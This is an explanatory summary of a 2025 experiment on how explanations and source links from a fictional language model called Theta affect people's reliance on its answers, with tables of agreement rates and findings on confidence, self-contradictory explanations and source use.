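Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect people who can't easily judge the answers themselves.

In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, which the researchers had prepared using real systems in 2024. Theta was wrong about half of the questions, but participants didn't know how often it was wrong. Its answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

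| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Correct overall | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |

Even when Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible. The amount of over-reliance is therefore not typical of everyday use, but comparing the columns is still informative.

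Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop for wrong answers. Copying Theta every time would have scored 50 per cent, and even the best version scored only slightly higher.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect these differences. When Theta was wrong, sources made people less likely to agree with it but more confident in whatever answer they gave. Average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

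Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Its wrong answer about Brazil, for example, put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it didn't. Because there were only three contradictions and the researchers hadn't added them on purpose, the difference may partly reflect the questions. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their remaining mistakes will be harder to spot.

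The sources could help only people who used them or noticed that they were missing, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time and accepted Theta's answer 63 per cent of the time. People who had sources but didn't open them gave the right answer 24 per cent of the time. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. People who clicked also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one.
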